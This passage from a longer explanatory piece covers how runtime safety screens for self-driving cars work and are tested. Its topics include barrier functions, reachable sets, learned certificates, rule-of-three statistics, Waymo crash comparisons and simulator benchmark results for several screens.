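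For the same two cars, with b_min = 4 m/s² and the other values from the example, RSS requires a minimum gap of 45.1 metres, so the rear car must brake at 4 m/s², while the barrier function lets it accelerate at 2 m/s². The rules differ because this h does not account for how hard the lead car might brake.

### When no action is permitted

The proof that h stays at zero or above assumes that the car can always carry out a permitted action, but real brakes have limits. Suppose a car that can brake at 5 m/s² is approaching a stationary lorry, and the network keeps proposing a constant speed.

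At 20 m/s, the screen first intervenes 70 metres from the lorry. The braking it requires peaks at about 4.2 m/s², which the car can achieve.

At 35 m/s, the screen first intervenes at 122.5 metres, exactly the distance the car needs to stop at full braking. At that point h is 70, well inside the region that counts as safe, and the condition requires only that the car not accelerate. By the time the condition requires hard braking, the car can no longer stop. The required braking soon exceeds 5 m/s², and no action the car can carry out meets the condition.

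The fault is in the choice of h, because 1.5 seconds of travel grows in proportion to speed while stopping distance grows with its square. A better choice uses both cars' stopping distances:

h = gap + v_f²/(2B) − v²/(2b),

where b is the braking the rear car can guarantee and B is the lead car's maximum. If the rear car brakes at b, h does not fall, however hard the lead car brakes up to B. There is therefore always a permitted action. The condition h ≥ 0 is the same as the stopping-distance condition in the machine-checked proof for two cars, so the barrier function now depends on a guess about the lead car's brakes, just as RSS does.

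*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) makes this check a separate step in designing a screen. It uses a standard model of a car with limited steering and a fixed, round obstacle. Its h requires more distance when the car points at the obstacle. In one example, the car must stay at least 4 metres from the obstacle's centre when facing away from it, and 7.7 metres when facing it. Before the screen is built, a program verifies that the car has a safe steering angle in every direction it could be facing. The result holds for any controller that proposes the steering, but only if the obstacle stays still.

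Even a carefully chosen h fails if the brakes become weaker than b. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a motorway where a patch of black ice near some obstacles lowers the friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.25. At 20 m/s, this would lengthen the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 82. The screen receives the new friction value only once the car is on the ice, when braking alone may not be enough.

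### Everywhere the other car could be

A minimum gap suits cars in a lane, but a planned path may swerve, merge or cross a junction. For such paths, the screen can check the plan against the reachable set of each road user, as the Munich screen does.

Suppose the lead car is 40 metres ahead of the rear car and moving at 20 m/s. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The table gives the possible positions of its rear bumper, measured from the rear car's starting point. The last column shows where the rear car would be if it held 20 m/s.

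| Time | Lead car could be at | Length of range | Rear car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 56–61 m | 5 m | 20 m |
| 2 s | 64–84 m | 20 m | 40 m |
| 3 s | 65–109 m | 44 m | 60 m |
| 4 s | 65–136 m | 71 m | 80 m |
| 5 s | 65–165 m | 100 m | 100 m |

A plan to hold 20 m/s for five seconds fails, because the rear car enters the range after 3.25 seconds. But if the car held its speed for half a second and then braked at 4 m/s², it would stop at 60 metres, 5 metres short of the range. The screen can therefore approve the first half second of the plan, with braking as the fallback. In a single lane, this check is the RSS calculation in another form, without the allowance for acceleration during the response time.

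The sets grow even faster when vehicles can move sideways. If the lead car can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², it could be a metre to either side after one second and 4 metres after two, far enough to reach the next lane. Ignoring the car's own size, the region it could occupy grows from about 10 square metres to 160. Doubling the horizon makes the region 16 times as large, as long as the car could still be braking.

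The Munich screen keeps these regions manageable by looking only a few seconds ahead and leaving out movements that traffic law forbids, but each movement left out adds an assumption to the proof.

The maximum speed assumed for pedestrians can matter a great deal. Measurements that IEEE collected range from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction illegally, which is about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. Someone who can walk at up to 1.8 m/s could be anywhere within 3.6 metres after two seconds. At 12.4 m/s, the distance is nearly 25 metres, so someone on the pavement could be anywhere across the width of most streets. No engineer would use that limit for everyone at the kerb, but any lower limit excludes a speed that has been measured.

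### Learned certificates

Two cars in one lane need only a short formula for h. For a vehicle that steers, slides and has many state variables, researchers often can't find a formula, so they train a neural network to compute h. They call the network a certificate because, if it meets certain conditions everywhere, it proves that the system is safe. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the conditions for a barrier function:

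- h is zero or more in every starting state.
- h is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever h is zero or more, the controller's action keeps h from falling too fast.

During training, a program picks sample states and adjusts the network when the network breaks a condition at one of them. The finished network may meet the conditions at every sample and still break them at states in between. A screen that uses the network would then approve some actions that lead to a crash.

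*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) tested a learned barrier function of this kind in simulation. A unicycle robot, a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns, followed a path from a neural planner, and the barrier function overrode the controller when a command appeared unsafe. Only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. Nath and colleagues blame the training method, which enforced the conditions only at sampled states.

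The result is a clear reason not to trust such a certificate without verification, but it doesn't give a failure rate for learned screens in general. It comes from one task, with a robot instead of a car, and one barrier function, which the researchers used as a comparison for their own method.

Their method needs no certificate. A network of at most 100 neurons steers the robot along paths from the large planner. For each path, a verifier computes every state the robot could reach, and the researchers keep the path only if all those states are safe. When the planner proposes a new path, the robot follows the most similar verified path instead. Every run from a verified starting state is then safe within the model. Verifying a path for the unicycle took between 52 and 101 seconds, so a car could not verify each new proposal while driving.

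Samples can easily miss a failure. In another experiment, they ran a million simulations of a small drone flying past an obstacle and found only seven collisions. The computed reachable set overlapped the obstacle, which immediately showed that a collision might be possible.

### Verifying the certificate

A certificate can be much smaller than the driving network it checks, so verification tools are more likely to succeed on it. But it is still a neural network, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for verifying certificates scale poorly to deep networks.

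Henzinger and colleagues report how one tool performed on four learned barrier functions for a satellite approaching another. The tool verified a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons in 50 seconds, and one with four layers of eight in 253 seconds. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not reached a result after two hours. It took six seconds to find that a network with 16 layers of 16 neurons was not a valid certificate.

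They propose checking the certificate during operation, and only in the region the satellite could soon reach. The check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. For the invalid network, it found a violation in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. The longer horizon covers a larger region, so it catches more faults but also includes states the satellite may never enter. A warning can also come too late if the satellite is already close to the edge of the safe region.

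In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) verified a certificate for a one-tenth-scale car before using it in a screen. The certificate has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its inputs are the car's sideways distance from its path, its heading error and the free space on its left and right.

The researchers train the certificate, search for whole regions where it breaks the conditions, and retrain it on states from those regions until they find no more. A verifier then checks every state in the model to establish that no state the certificate marks as safe breaks the limits, and that a simple backup controller always takes the car from one such state to another. If the verifier finds a counterexample, training continues. The process took about 29 minutes on average for the small car, while an earlier method that searched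 for single counterexamples had not finished after 150 minutes.

The screen predicts the next state for each proposed command. If that state is safe according to the certificate, the car carries out the command. Otherwise, the backup controller steers. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the unscreened car collided every time and the screened car never did. The screen intervened 58% of the time on average. Some of these interventions were probably unnecessary, because the certificate covers only about 62% of the states from which the backup controller would keep the car safe.

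The backup controller, which is the one the proof covers, collided in four of the five runs when it drove alone, probably because the simulation differed too much from the verified model, in which the free space on each side never changes and the steering responds at once. The screened car could also brake when it was about to leave the certified region. The proof doesn't cover this braking, which may partly explain the perfect result. The researchers also ran the screen on a real model car, which got past six obstacles on a track it had not driven before.

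The certificate has no input for another vehicle's speed. To use such a certificate for car following, engineers would have to add the lead car's speed as an input and give the verifier a limit on how hard that car might brake, so they would still need to choose a value for b_max.

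## What exactly is tested, and how much testing is enough?

Whatever rule a screen applies, someone still has to test how well the car drives on real roads. The most direct way is to let it drive and count the crashes, but fatal ones are so rare that this takes hundreds of millions of miles. Testing the screen separately takes far fewer trials, because engineers can give it one unsafe proposal after another instead of waiting for the network to make them.

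### The rule of three

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is p deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A car with a rate above 3/n would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one death in those miles. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate and call this shortcut the rule of three. It works for any rare event in a long series of independent trials.

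About 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2025, according to a projection by the national road-safety agency, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). To show that a self-driving car does no worse, a company would need about 273 million miles without a death. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. It was 252 million miles at the 2024 rate of 1.19, and it rises to 294 million at the national rate of 1.02 that FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives for that half-year.

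These figures assume no deaths. After one death, the upper bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the company would need 431 million miles to match the 2025 rate.

Many good cars would also fail the test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a car with half the average death rate, and 74% for one with a tenth of it. A company can only expect to pass if its car is much safer than human drivers, or if it drives many more miles.

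Under the rule of three, demonstrating the stricter target of one death per billion hours requires 90 billion miles without a death, and the count restarts after every software change. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate 30 billion miles, which is too few because it covers only a billion hours at 30 mph.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2025 death rate, that would be almost exactly enough to satisfy the rule of three if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

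Injuries are hundreds of times as common as deaths, so measuring their rate takes much less driving. The table compares crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and human drivers in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

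The counts include crashes that were other people's fault. There were 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance.

Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo counts crashes per mile for its own cars, so a fair comparison has to use the per-driver rate for people too. For the whole country in 2022, using that rate would have raised the human figure from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

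NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The correction is uncertain, but without it Waymo's injury rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo, analyzed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and an injury crash rate 81% below. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. Waymo's later figures, based on 21 million miles there, show 84% fewer injury crashes. IIHS could not do the same analysis for other companies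 because they don't have to publish their mileage.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the cars operate, but it covers a limited kind of driving. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The cars also keep to slower streets. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of the cars' crashes in the IIHS data happened where the limit was under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

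Crash counts can also miss a problem that hasn't hurt anyone yet. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways because the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

The bigger problem for evaluating screens is that these rates describe a whole service, including its maps, sensors and remote staff, so they don't show how many crashes a separate check on the car's actions would prevent. They also pool every software release since 2020. Waymo uses other methods, including simulation and a safety case, to decide whether a new release is ready.

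A large fleet could at least check a new release's rate of injury crashes quite fast. In 5 million miles, average drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their past rate, would have three or four. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but the new software would already be carrying passengers by the time the fleet had driven those miles.

### The measures of a screen

To test a screen separately, engineers give it proposals and record what it does with each one. There are four possible results:

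| | Screen passes the proposal | Screen blocks or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is unsafe | missed unsafe action | correct intervention |
| Proposal is safe | correct pass | needless intervention |

The miss rate is the share of unsafe proposals that get through. It means little without the rate of needless interventions, because a screen that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. This can happen by accident, as *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) shows. The researchers trained a model to predict the results of different driving actions in a simulator, and it could pick better actions, on average, than a fixed default. They then added a guard that was meant to allow an alternative to the default only if the car would keep its distance from others. The guard needed such wide error margins to be reliable that it rejected every alternative.

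Even a low rate of needless interventions matters, because nearly all proposals are safe. Suppose a network makes ten proposals a second and one unsafe proposal every 10,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph, one proposal in 12 million is unsafe. A screen that wrongly blocks only one safe proposal in 100,000 would then brake needlessly 120 times for every unsafe proposal, or about once every 83 miles.

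Engineers also have to measure how long the screen takes to decide. The average isn't enough, because it doesn't show how often the screen runs late. A screen that has 100 milliseconds for each decision might take 20 on average but still run late once in 10,000 decisions. At ten decisions a second, it would run late about every 17 minutes, and each time the car would start its fallback. A test on quiet roads would underestimate how long the screen takes on busier ones.

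The fallback's success should be measured separately, because rejecting an unsafe action only helps if the car then gets to safety. Engineers can record how often the car reaches the planned stopping place without touching anything, how hard it has to brake and how much room is left. They should start these runs from states in which the check intervenes, because a car that can always stop from 30 mph on an empty track may not manage it halfway through a lane change.

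Even if all of this goes well, the screen can still do harm, for example if its braking causes rear-end crashes. Front-to-rear collisions are already the largest group in Waymo's injury data, with 88 crashes. Their rate is 48% below the human rate, compared with 96% below for crashes at intersections. Turnbull (2026), in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often than people did, but other drivers ran into them only 40% less often. An automated car has much less control over the driver behind it. The most important measure is therefore net harm, the total damage and injury with the screen on compared with the screen off.

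### Where the unsafe proposals come from

A good network rarely outputs dangerous actions, so engineers have to find or create some to test the check. They can do this in several ways, each with its own bias.

In fault injection, an engineer deliberately corrupts the network's output. The engineer can replace its trajectory with full acceleration, shift its steering to one side or repeat an old plan after the scene has changed. These faults are easy to produce in large numbers, but many are so crude that any working check should catch them, such as accelerating into a parked lorry.

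What a test covers also depends on where the engineer puts the fault. Changing the trajectory tests only the screen's check, because the screen still receives correct data about the road. Deleting a pedestrian from the sensor data tests whether the screen can detect her any other way.

In adversarial search, a program varies the proposal, the gap and the other cars' movements, and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a crash without triggering the screen. This is probably the best way to find faults, but it can't show how often they occur on the road, because the program deliberately seeks them out. If it finds 12 misses in 3,000 attempts, the screen's miss rate on the road could be far below 0.4%. Even if the program finds no misses, a better search might still find some.

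Recorded near misses and crashes are realistic but scarce. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests show how a system handles situations that have killed people. But human crashes are a poor sample of a network's mistakes, because human drivers fall asleep and speed, while a network is more likely to misidentify an unusual object.

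The most representative proposals are the network's own errors, collected over long drives in simulation or with a safety driver. At one error per 10,000 miles, collecting 3,000 would take 30 million miles. That would be expensive on the road but possible in a simulator, if the simulator provokes the same errors as real streets. A sensible test would use all these sources, with adversarial search to find faults and the network's own errors to estimate rates.

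### Who decides what was unsafe

Someone also has to label each proposal as safe or unsafe without using the screen's own rule. If the labels come from that rule, the screen can't be wrong, which is why Pek's thesis reports that no unsafe inputs passed.

The most common mistake is to judge a proposed action by the car's own estimate of its surroundings. Barak Or's *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, including its reaction time and a safety margin, but because something blocks its view, it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space. If an old map shows the aisle as empty, the robot's checks all pass and it drives on, and a test that used the same map would count the decision as correct.

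This is what Or, who runs a company called STATE16, calls a silent failure. He defines it as a case where the check approves an action it would have rejected if given the true state, or approves one on evidence too weak to justify any approval. The second condition covers a robot that drives blindly down an aisle that happens to be empty, which a crash count would miss.

However, this definition misses errors in the rule itself, because it applies the same check to the true state. A screen that ignores cyclists would approve a turn across a cyclist's path even with perfect information, so the approval wouldn't count as a failure. To catch such errors, the label has to depend on what would happen next.

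In a simulator, engineers can switch off the check, let the car carry out the proposal, and see whether it crashes. One run isn't enough, because a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre succeeds if nobody is coming. They can repeat the run many times with different behaviour from the other road users and call the proposal unsafe if the car crashes in more than a set share of runs. Alternatively, they can use a slower program, with access to every true position, to search for an escape route. If it finds none, the proposal was unsafe even if the car didn't crash.

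For recordings of real traffic, people usually have to judge whether each proposed action was safe. They should do so without knowing what the screen did, and they should review proposals it passed as well as those it blocked. Pek's review covered only rejections, 101 of them, so it could reveal needless interventions but not unsafe proposals that the screen had passed.

The labels need to be very accurate. If 30 of 3,000 proposals labelled unsafe are really harmless, a perfect screen would pass those 30 and appear to have a miss rate of 1%. Engineers can inspect each apparent miss by hand and correct the label. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because passing an unsafe proposal labelled safe counts as correct, so nobody inspects it.

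### Two futures from one instant

Comparing one drive with the screen on and another with it off is a poor way to measure net harm. After a minute or two the cars will have met different traffic, and a crash in one drive may have nothing to do with the screen.

A fairer method is to save the whole simulation when the network makes its proposal and run two copies from there, one with the screen and one without. Both copies start with the same positions, speeds, weather and hidden pedestrians. Each road user should also have its own fixed stream of random numbers, so that a cyclist who swerves by chance in one copy also swerves in the other. Any difference in the outcome must then come from the screen.

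Suppose engineers do this for 10,000 saved moments, and the car crashes in 60 of them without the screen and in 12 with it. Comparing the runs in each pair might show that the screen prevented 56 crashes, failed to prevent four and caused eight others. The engineers most need to study those eight, but they could not have identified them from two separate sets of drives, even if the totals had been the same.

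BranchDrive uses a similar design, but to train and compare prediction models. At each decision point in the CARLA driving simulator, Khanzada and colleagues recorded 13 futures. In one, an expert driving program kept driving as normal. In each of the other 12, the car accelerated, braked, steered left, or steered right at one of three strengths for 2.5 seconds before the expert program took over again.

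Their simulator replayed each route from the start rather than resuming from a saved moment, and replaying can introduce small differences before the branch. They checked the replays against the original and kept 7,878 of 24,116 attempted runs, in 606 complete groups. Because the starting points may still differ slightly, they do not claim to have measured exact causal effects.

Each copy has to run long enough for the consequences to appear, and the other drivers in it must be able to react. If they only repeat recorded movements, a car that brakes suddenly may be hit by a simulated driver when a real one would have slowed down.

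Scoring the proposed path without driving it is quicker, but the score can be misleading. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared eight driving networks on two benchmarks. One scores a single four-second plan against recorded traffic, and the other has the network drive whole routes in a simulator. Collision-avoidance scores on the short plans had a correlation of only 0.45 with overall scores on the routes, where 1 would mean that both ranked the networks in the same order. Scores for the car's progress on the short plans had a correlation of 0.83 with the overall route scores.

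The lower figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight networks, whose collision scores all fall between 97.8% and 99.5%. Wang and colleagues also note that the network with the best collision score came only fifth on the routes. They blame penalties for slow driving, but they also say that their version of the benchmark scores speed separately, so the cause may be something else. Even so, engineers should not assume that a screen that improves each plan's score will also improve the whole drive.

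### From 3,000 proposals to 10 million miles

Suppose a screen has stopped all 3,000 unsafe proposals it was tested on. By the rule of three, its miss rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the network makes one unsafe proposal every 10,000 miles and the screen misses at most one in 1,000 of them, an unsafe action gets through at most once every 10 million miles on average.

The test is efficient because each unsafe proposal tested replaces the 10,000 miles of driving it would take to encounter one on the road. The next table shows how much driving the test can replace, assuming the check misses no unsafe proposals.

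| Unsafe proposals tested | Upper bound on the miss rate | At most one unsafe action gets through every |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million miles |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 million miles |
| 27,300 | 0.011% | 91 million miles |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 billion miles |

The 91 million miles in the third row is the average distance between road deaths in the United States in 2025. A company that wanted to match that average, and assumed that every unsafe action kills someone, would need 27,300 test proposals instead of 273 million test miles. Most unsafe actions don't cause a death, so 3,000 might be enough. The amount of testing needed depends on how much harm an average miss does, which engineers also have to estimate.

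The network's error rate is also an estimate. If it comes from ten errors in 100,000 miles, the true rate could be as high as one in 5,900 miles. The result for 3,000 proposals then drops from 10 million miles to 5.9 million.

A larger problem is that the 3,000 proposals may not resemble the network's real errors. Suppose 2,900 are crude, such as full acceleration towards a parked lorry, and 100 are subtle, such as a merge with slightly too little room. The 100 subtle tests only show that the screen misses fewer than 3% of subtle errors. If half of the errors on the road are subtle, the upper bound on the overall miss rate is about 1.5%, or 15 times the 0.1% bound.

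The proposals may also be near-copies of each other. If the engineers take 100 consecutive proposals from each of 30 dangerous moments, they have run closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and the bound is 10%. Khanzada and colleagues therefore treat their 7,878 runs as 606 independent groups. With no misses, 606 trials would give a bound of 0.5%, while counting every run would give a misleading 0.04%.

Finally, the multiplication assumes that the network and the screen fail independently. The exact formula is

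rate of unsafe actions = rate of unsafe proposals × miss rate on those proposals.

This always holds, but the miss rate here is the share of the network's real errors that the screen misses, in the conditions that caused those errors. Engineers who inject faults in clear weather measure a different miss rate. The two rates are equal only if whatever confused the network has no effect on the screen.

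That is unlikely if the network and the screen rely on the same cameras. Suppose one in 20 of the network's errors happens because the cameras failed to show a pedestrian, and the screen misses her too. The screen then misses at least 5% of the real errors, however well it did in the test. An unsafe action gets through every 200,000 miles, 50 times as often as calculated. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this problem. To reveal it, engineers would have to corrupt the shared sensor data, or collect real errors together with everything the screen received at the time.

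### Which parts a proof can cover

Proof can replace some of this testing. The table divides the work for a typical screen.

| Part | What a proof can establish | What engineers have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Every action the screen passes obeys the rule in the estimated state | How often an action that obeys the rule is still unsafe |
| State estimate | The decision remains correct for any error within a stated margin | How often the errors exceed that margin |
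| Timing | The longest computing time, if the program has a fixed limit on its steps and runs on a known processor | Delays in the sensors, and how often the screen runs out of time |
| Fallback | The car reaches a safe state in the model | Whether the brakes, the tyres and other drivers match the model |
| Connections | No command in the design can bypass the screen | Whether the finished car matches the design |

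Needless interventions and net harm are mostly matters for measurement, because they depend on how often each situation comes up in traffic.

If engineers have proved that the decision program applies its rule correctly, they can run few tests of that and focus most of their testing on what the proof doesn't cover, especially the sensors. The proof still holds when the network changes, but the measured miss rate may not, because a new network can make new kinds of mistakes. Engineers would have to collect a fresh sample of unsafe proposals after each update, which is still far less work than driving another 273 million miles.

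## What have tests of screens in driving found?

Few researchers have tested a driving screen on thousands of labelled unsafe proposals. Most let a learned planner drive through a simulator, once with a screen and once without, and count the collisions. In tests from 2026, screens prevented from a sixth to all of the collisions, but some of the screened cars reached their destinations less often.

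### Two early trials

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* presents Simplex-Drive, a 2021 Simplex system with a verified switch. Its learned controller was trained by trial and error, and its simple, trusted controller uses velocity obstacles. A velocity obstacle is the set of speeds and directions that would lead to a collision with another vehicle if that vehicle kept moving as it is now. The simple controller picks a velocity outside all of these sets. In simulated lane changes in dense traffic, the combined system stayed safe even when the learned controller headed into danger, and the car drove as well as before.

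Two years later, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, put a formally verified fallback on a vehicle one-fifth the size of a car. The vehicle's main planner combines progress, smoothness and distance from obstacles into a single score and picks the best-scoring path, so it can give up safety margin for a faster or smoother drive. A little sensor noise may then cause a collision. The fallback takes over only when few actions could still avoid a collision. It reduced collisions significantly in demanding simulations with pedestrians and other vehicles.

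### Correcting a planner's path

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, leave the learned planner as it is and correct its path before the car follows it. Their system, CLRE, has three stages:

1. An optimiser starts from the planner's path and produces about ten candidates for the next three seconds. It rewards progress along the route and penalises getting close to other road users.
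2. A screen draws a box around the car and around each road user's predicted position, every quarter of a second. It rejects any path on which the car's box comes within 5 centimetres of another box. The car follows the best path that remains.
3. A forward radar limits the speed so that the car can stop before whatever is ahead, and triggers full braking if a collision is imminent.

The screen takes the predicted positions of other road users from the planner it is checking, so if the planner misses a pedestrian, the screen does too. Only the radar is independent of the planner. The screen also covers only the most likely movement of each road user, while the Munich screen covers every legal one. When Hu and colleagues included every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable path rose from 11.2% to 22.6%.

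When no path passes, the car follows the middle of its route at its current speed, unless the radar makes it slow down. This fallback isn't guaranteed to stop the car, so the induction proof for screens doesn't cover it.

The main test used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, covering 44 kinds of traffic scenario. A route counts as a success if the car finishes it in time without an infraction. The table shows the results for three published driving networks, each without and then with CLRE.

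| Planner | Routes | Collisions | Average share of route completed | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 220 | 117 → 97 | 55.7% → 71.5% | 20.9% → 28.6% |
| UniAD | 11 | 17 → 9 | 59.0% → 61.0% | 0% → 9.1% |
| DriveTransformer | 11 | 20 → 5 | 85.4% → 71.1% | 9.1% → 9.1% |

Adding CLRE to VAD cut collisions from 117 to 97, even though the car drove about a fifth further. Collisions per kilometre fell by 31%, from 8.19 to 5.62. Some of the extra distance came from routes where VAD alone had got stuck. On one, VAD held the brake at the starting point until time ran out, but with CLRE the car completed the route.

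DriveTransformer shows the opposite trade. With CLRE, collisions fell from 20 to 5, but the car covered about a sixth less of its routes. If collisions were proportional to distance, the shorter drives would explain a fall to only about 17. CLRE may have prevented the other 12, or the car may have stopped before it reached the hazard, which avoids a crash without showing that the car could have handled it. Only one of the 11 routes went well, with or without CLRE. The safety of the extra stops on a real road would depend on where the car stopped. Eleven routes are too few to say much about other roads.

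CLRE does more than screen actions, so Hu and colleagues removed its parts one at a time on 36 routes with VAD. The full system had 10 collisions. Without the radar and the modified braking, it had 16. Without the box check, it had 17 over almost the same distance. This last result is the study's best evidence that the screen itself reduces collisions, although a difference of seven could be partly chance.

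Removing the reward for progress had the largest effect. Collisions fell to two, the fewest of any version, but the car completed 15 of the 36 routes instead of 22, and its average speed dropped from 2.43 to 1.64 m/s.

CLRE isn't yet fast enough for a real car. VAD takes 132 milliseconds per decision on a powerful desktop computer, and CLRE adds another 100. The simulator is set to receive a command every 50 milliseconds, but it pauses until the command arrives.

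### When no proposal passes

A screen that only brakes can leave the car stuck behind an obstacle indefinitely. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a study by researchers at UCLA and three other universities, adds a way for the car to start moving again. Its rule-based check scores each proposed trajectory for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, lane keeping and progress, and rejects any that score too low. The check uses a separate detector with cameras and laser sensors, and a vision-language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) helps find missed objects and discard false detections.

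If no trajectory passes, the language model picks a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as creeping forward, reversing or steering around the obstacle. An ordinary program turns the choice into possible paths, which must pass the same rules. If they all fail, the language model gets the reasons and tries again. If three attempts in total fail, the car brakes.

Most of the tests used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that pairs ordinary routes with versions containing unusual hazards, such as animals on the road and a wall with a picture of a road on it. The researchers added the parts one by one to a planner called SparseDriveV2.

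| Set-up | Successful routes | Collisions per route | Times per km that no proposal passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 | – |
| Check added | 60.0% | 0.095 | – |
| Better detection added | 74.0% | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| Recovery added | 83.4% | 0.145 | 20.3 |
| Same, with true positions from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 | 26.2 |

The check alone prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but success fell slightly because a car that brakes and stays stopped doesn't finish its route. Better detection reduced collisions and raised success. Driving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it, so adding recovery nearly tripled the collisions while raising success by another nine percentage points, the opposite of the trade-off with DriveTransformer.

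The last row gives a rare measure of how much imperfect perception weakens a screen. When the system was given true positions, success rose by seven points and collisions fell by about a quarter. *AutoAgent0* calls perception the main remaining bottleneck, which is a fair description of the success rate. But about three-quarters of the collisions remained even with true positions, so most must have another cause, such as a poor choice of manoeuvre or a wrong prediction.

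The choice of manoeuvre matters. When the researchers replaced the language model's choice with a random one, the car had 0.210 collisions per route and succeeded slightly less often than if it had only braked. Replacing Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra left success at 83.4% and reduced collisions to 0.125 per route.

Weaker planners gained more from the system. The success rate rose from 32% to 69% for UniAD, but only from 85% to 90% for BridgeDrive, the best planner in the test. On a second, photorealistic benchmark, SparseDriveV2's success rate rose from 49% to 64%, but its ride became less comfortable.

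The study also compared AutoAgent0 with more conventional screens on 160 routes, with one run per route. SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded on 63.8% of the routes. An RSS monitor reduced this to 55.6%, a predictive filter that controlled only the speed to 48.8%, and a monitor that slowed the car when the planner's uncertainty seemed high to 46.3%. AutoAgent0 succeeded on 83.8%.

This comparison is unfair to the conventional screens because their corrections took effect only if they scored higher than the planner's own trajectory. In one run, animals crossed the road and the RSS monitor's correction was to brake, but the planner's trajectory scored higher, so the car drove on and crashed. A screen that the planner can outscore doesn't satisfy the narrow claim, because actions that break the rule still reach the brakes and steering. The result is therefore weak evidence of how RSS would perform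 if its corrections always overrode the planner.

Recovery is slow as well. Opus 5 typically took 4.7 seconds to answer, during which a car at 10 m/s would travel 47 metres. On a real road, the car would have to brake before choosing a manoeuvre.

### A barrier function that looks ahead to a standstill

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) combines a control barrier function, h, with a braking fallback. At each step, the screen predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. h is the smallest clearance in that prediction minus a small required distance. As long as h is zero or more, the screen always permits at least one action, which is to brake as predicted. Like other barrier functions, h lets the screen correct a bad action early and by a small amount. It also has a proof,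 unlike the learned barrier function that kept only 46.4% of a robot's runs safe.

The screen had ideal information because every vehicle in the simulation was automated and broadcast its exact state and route to the others without delay, and there were no pedestrians. The roads were a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12, both copied from real places in Aachen. To make the test hard, the researchers used ten controllers from early in training that still drove fast and crashed often. They ran each screen 60 times, for one simulated minute per run.

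| Screen | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed | Fallbacks per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | – |
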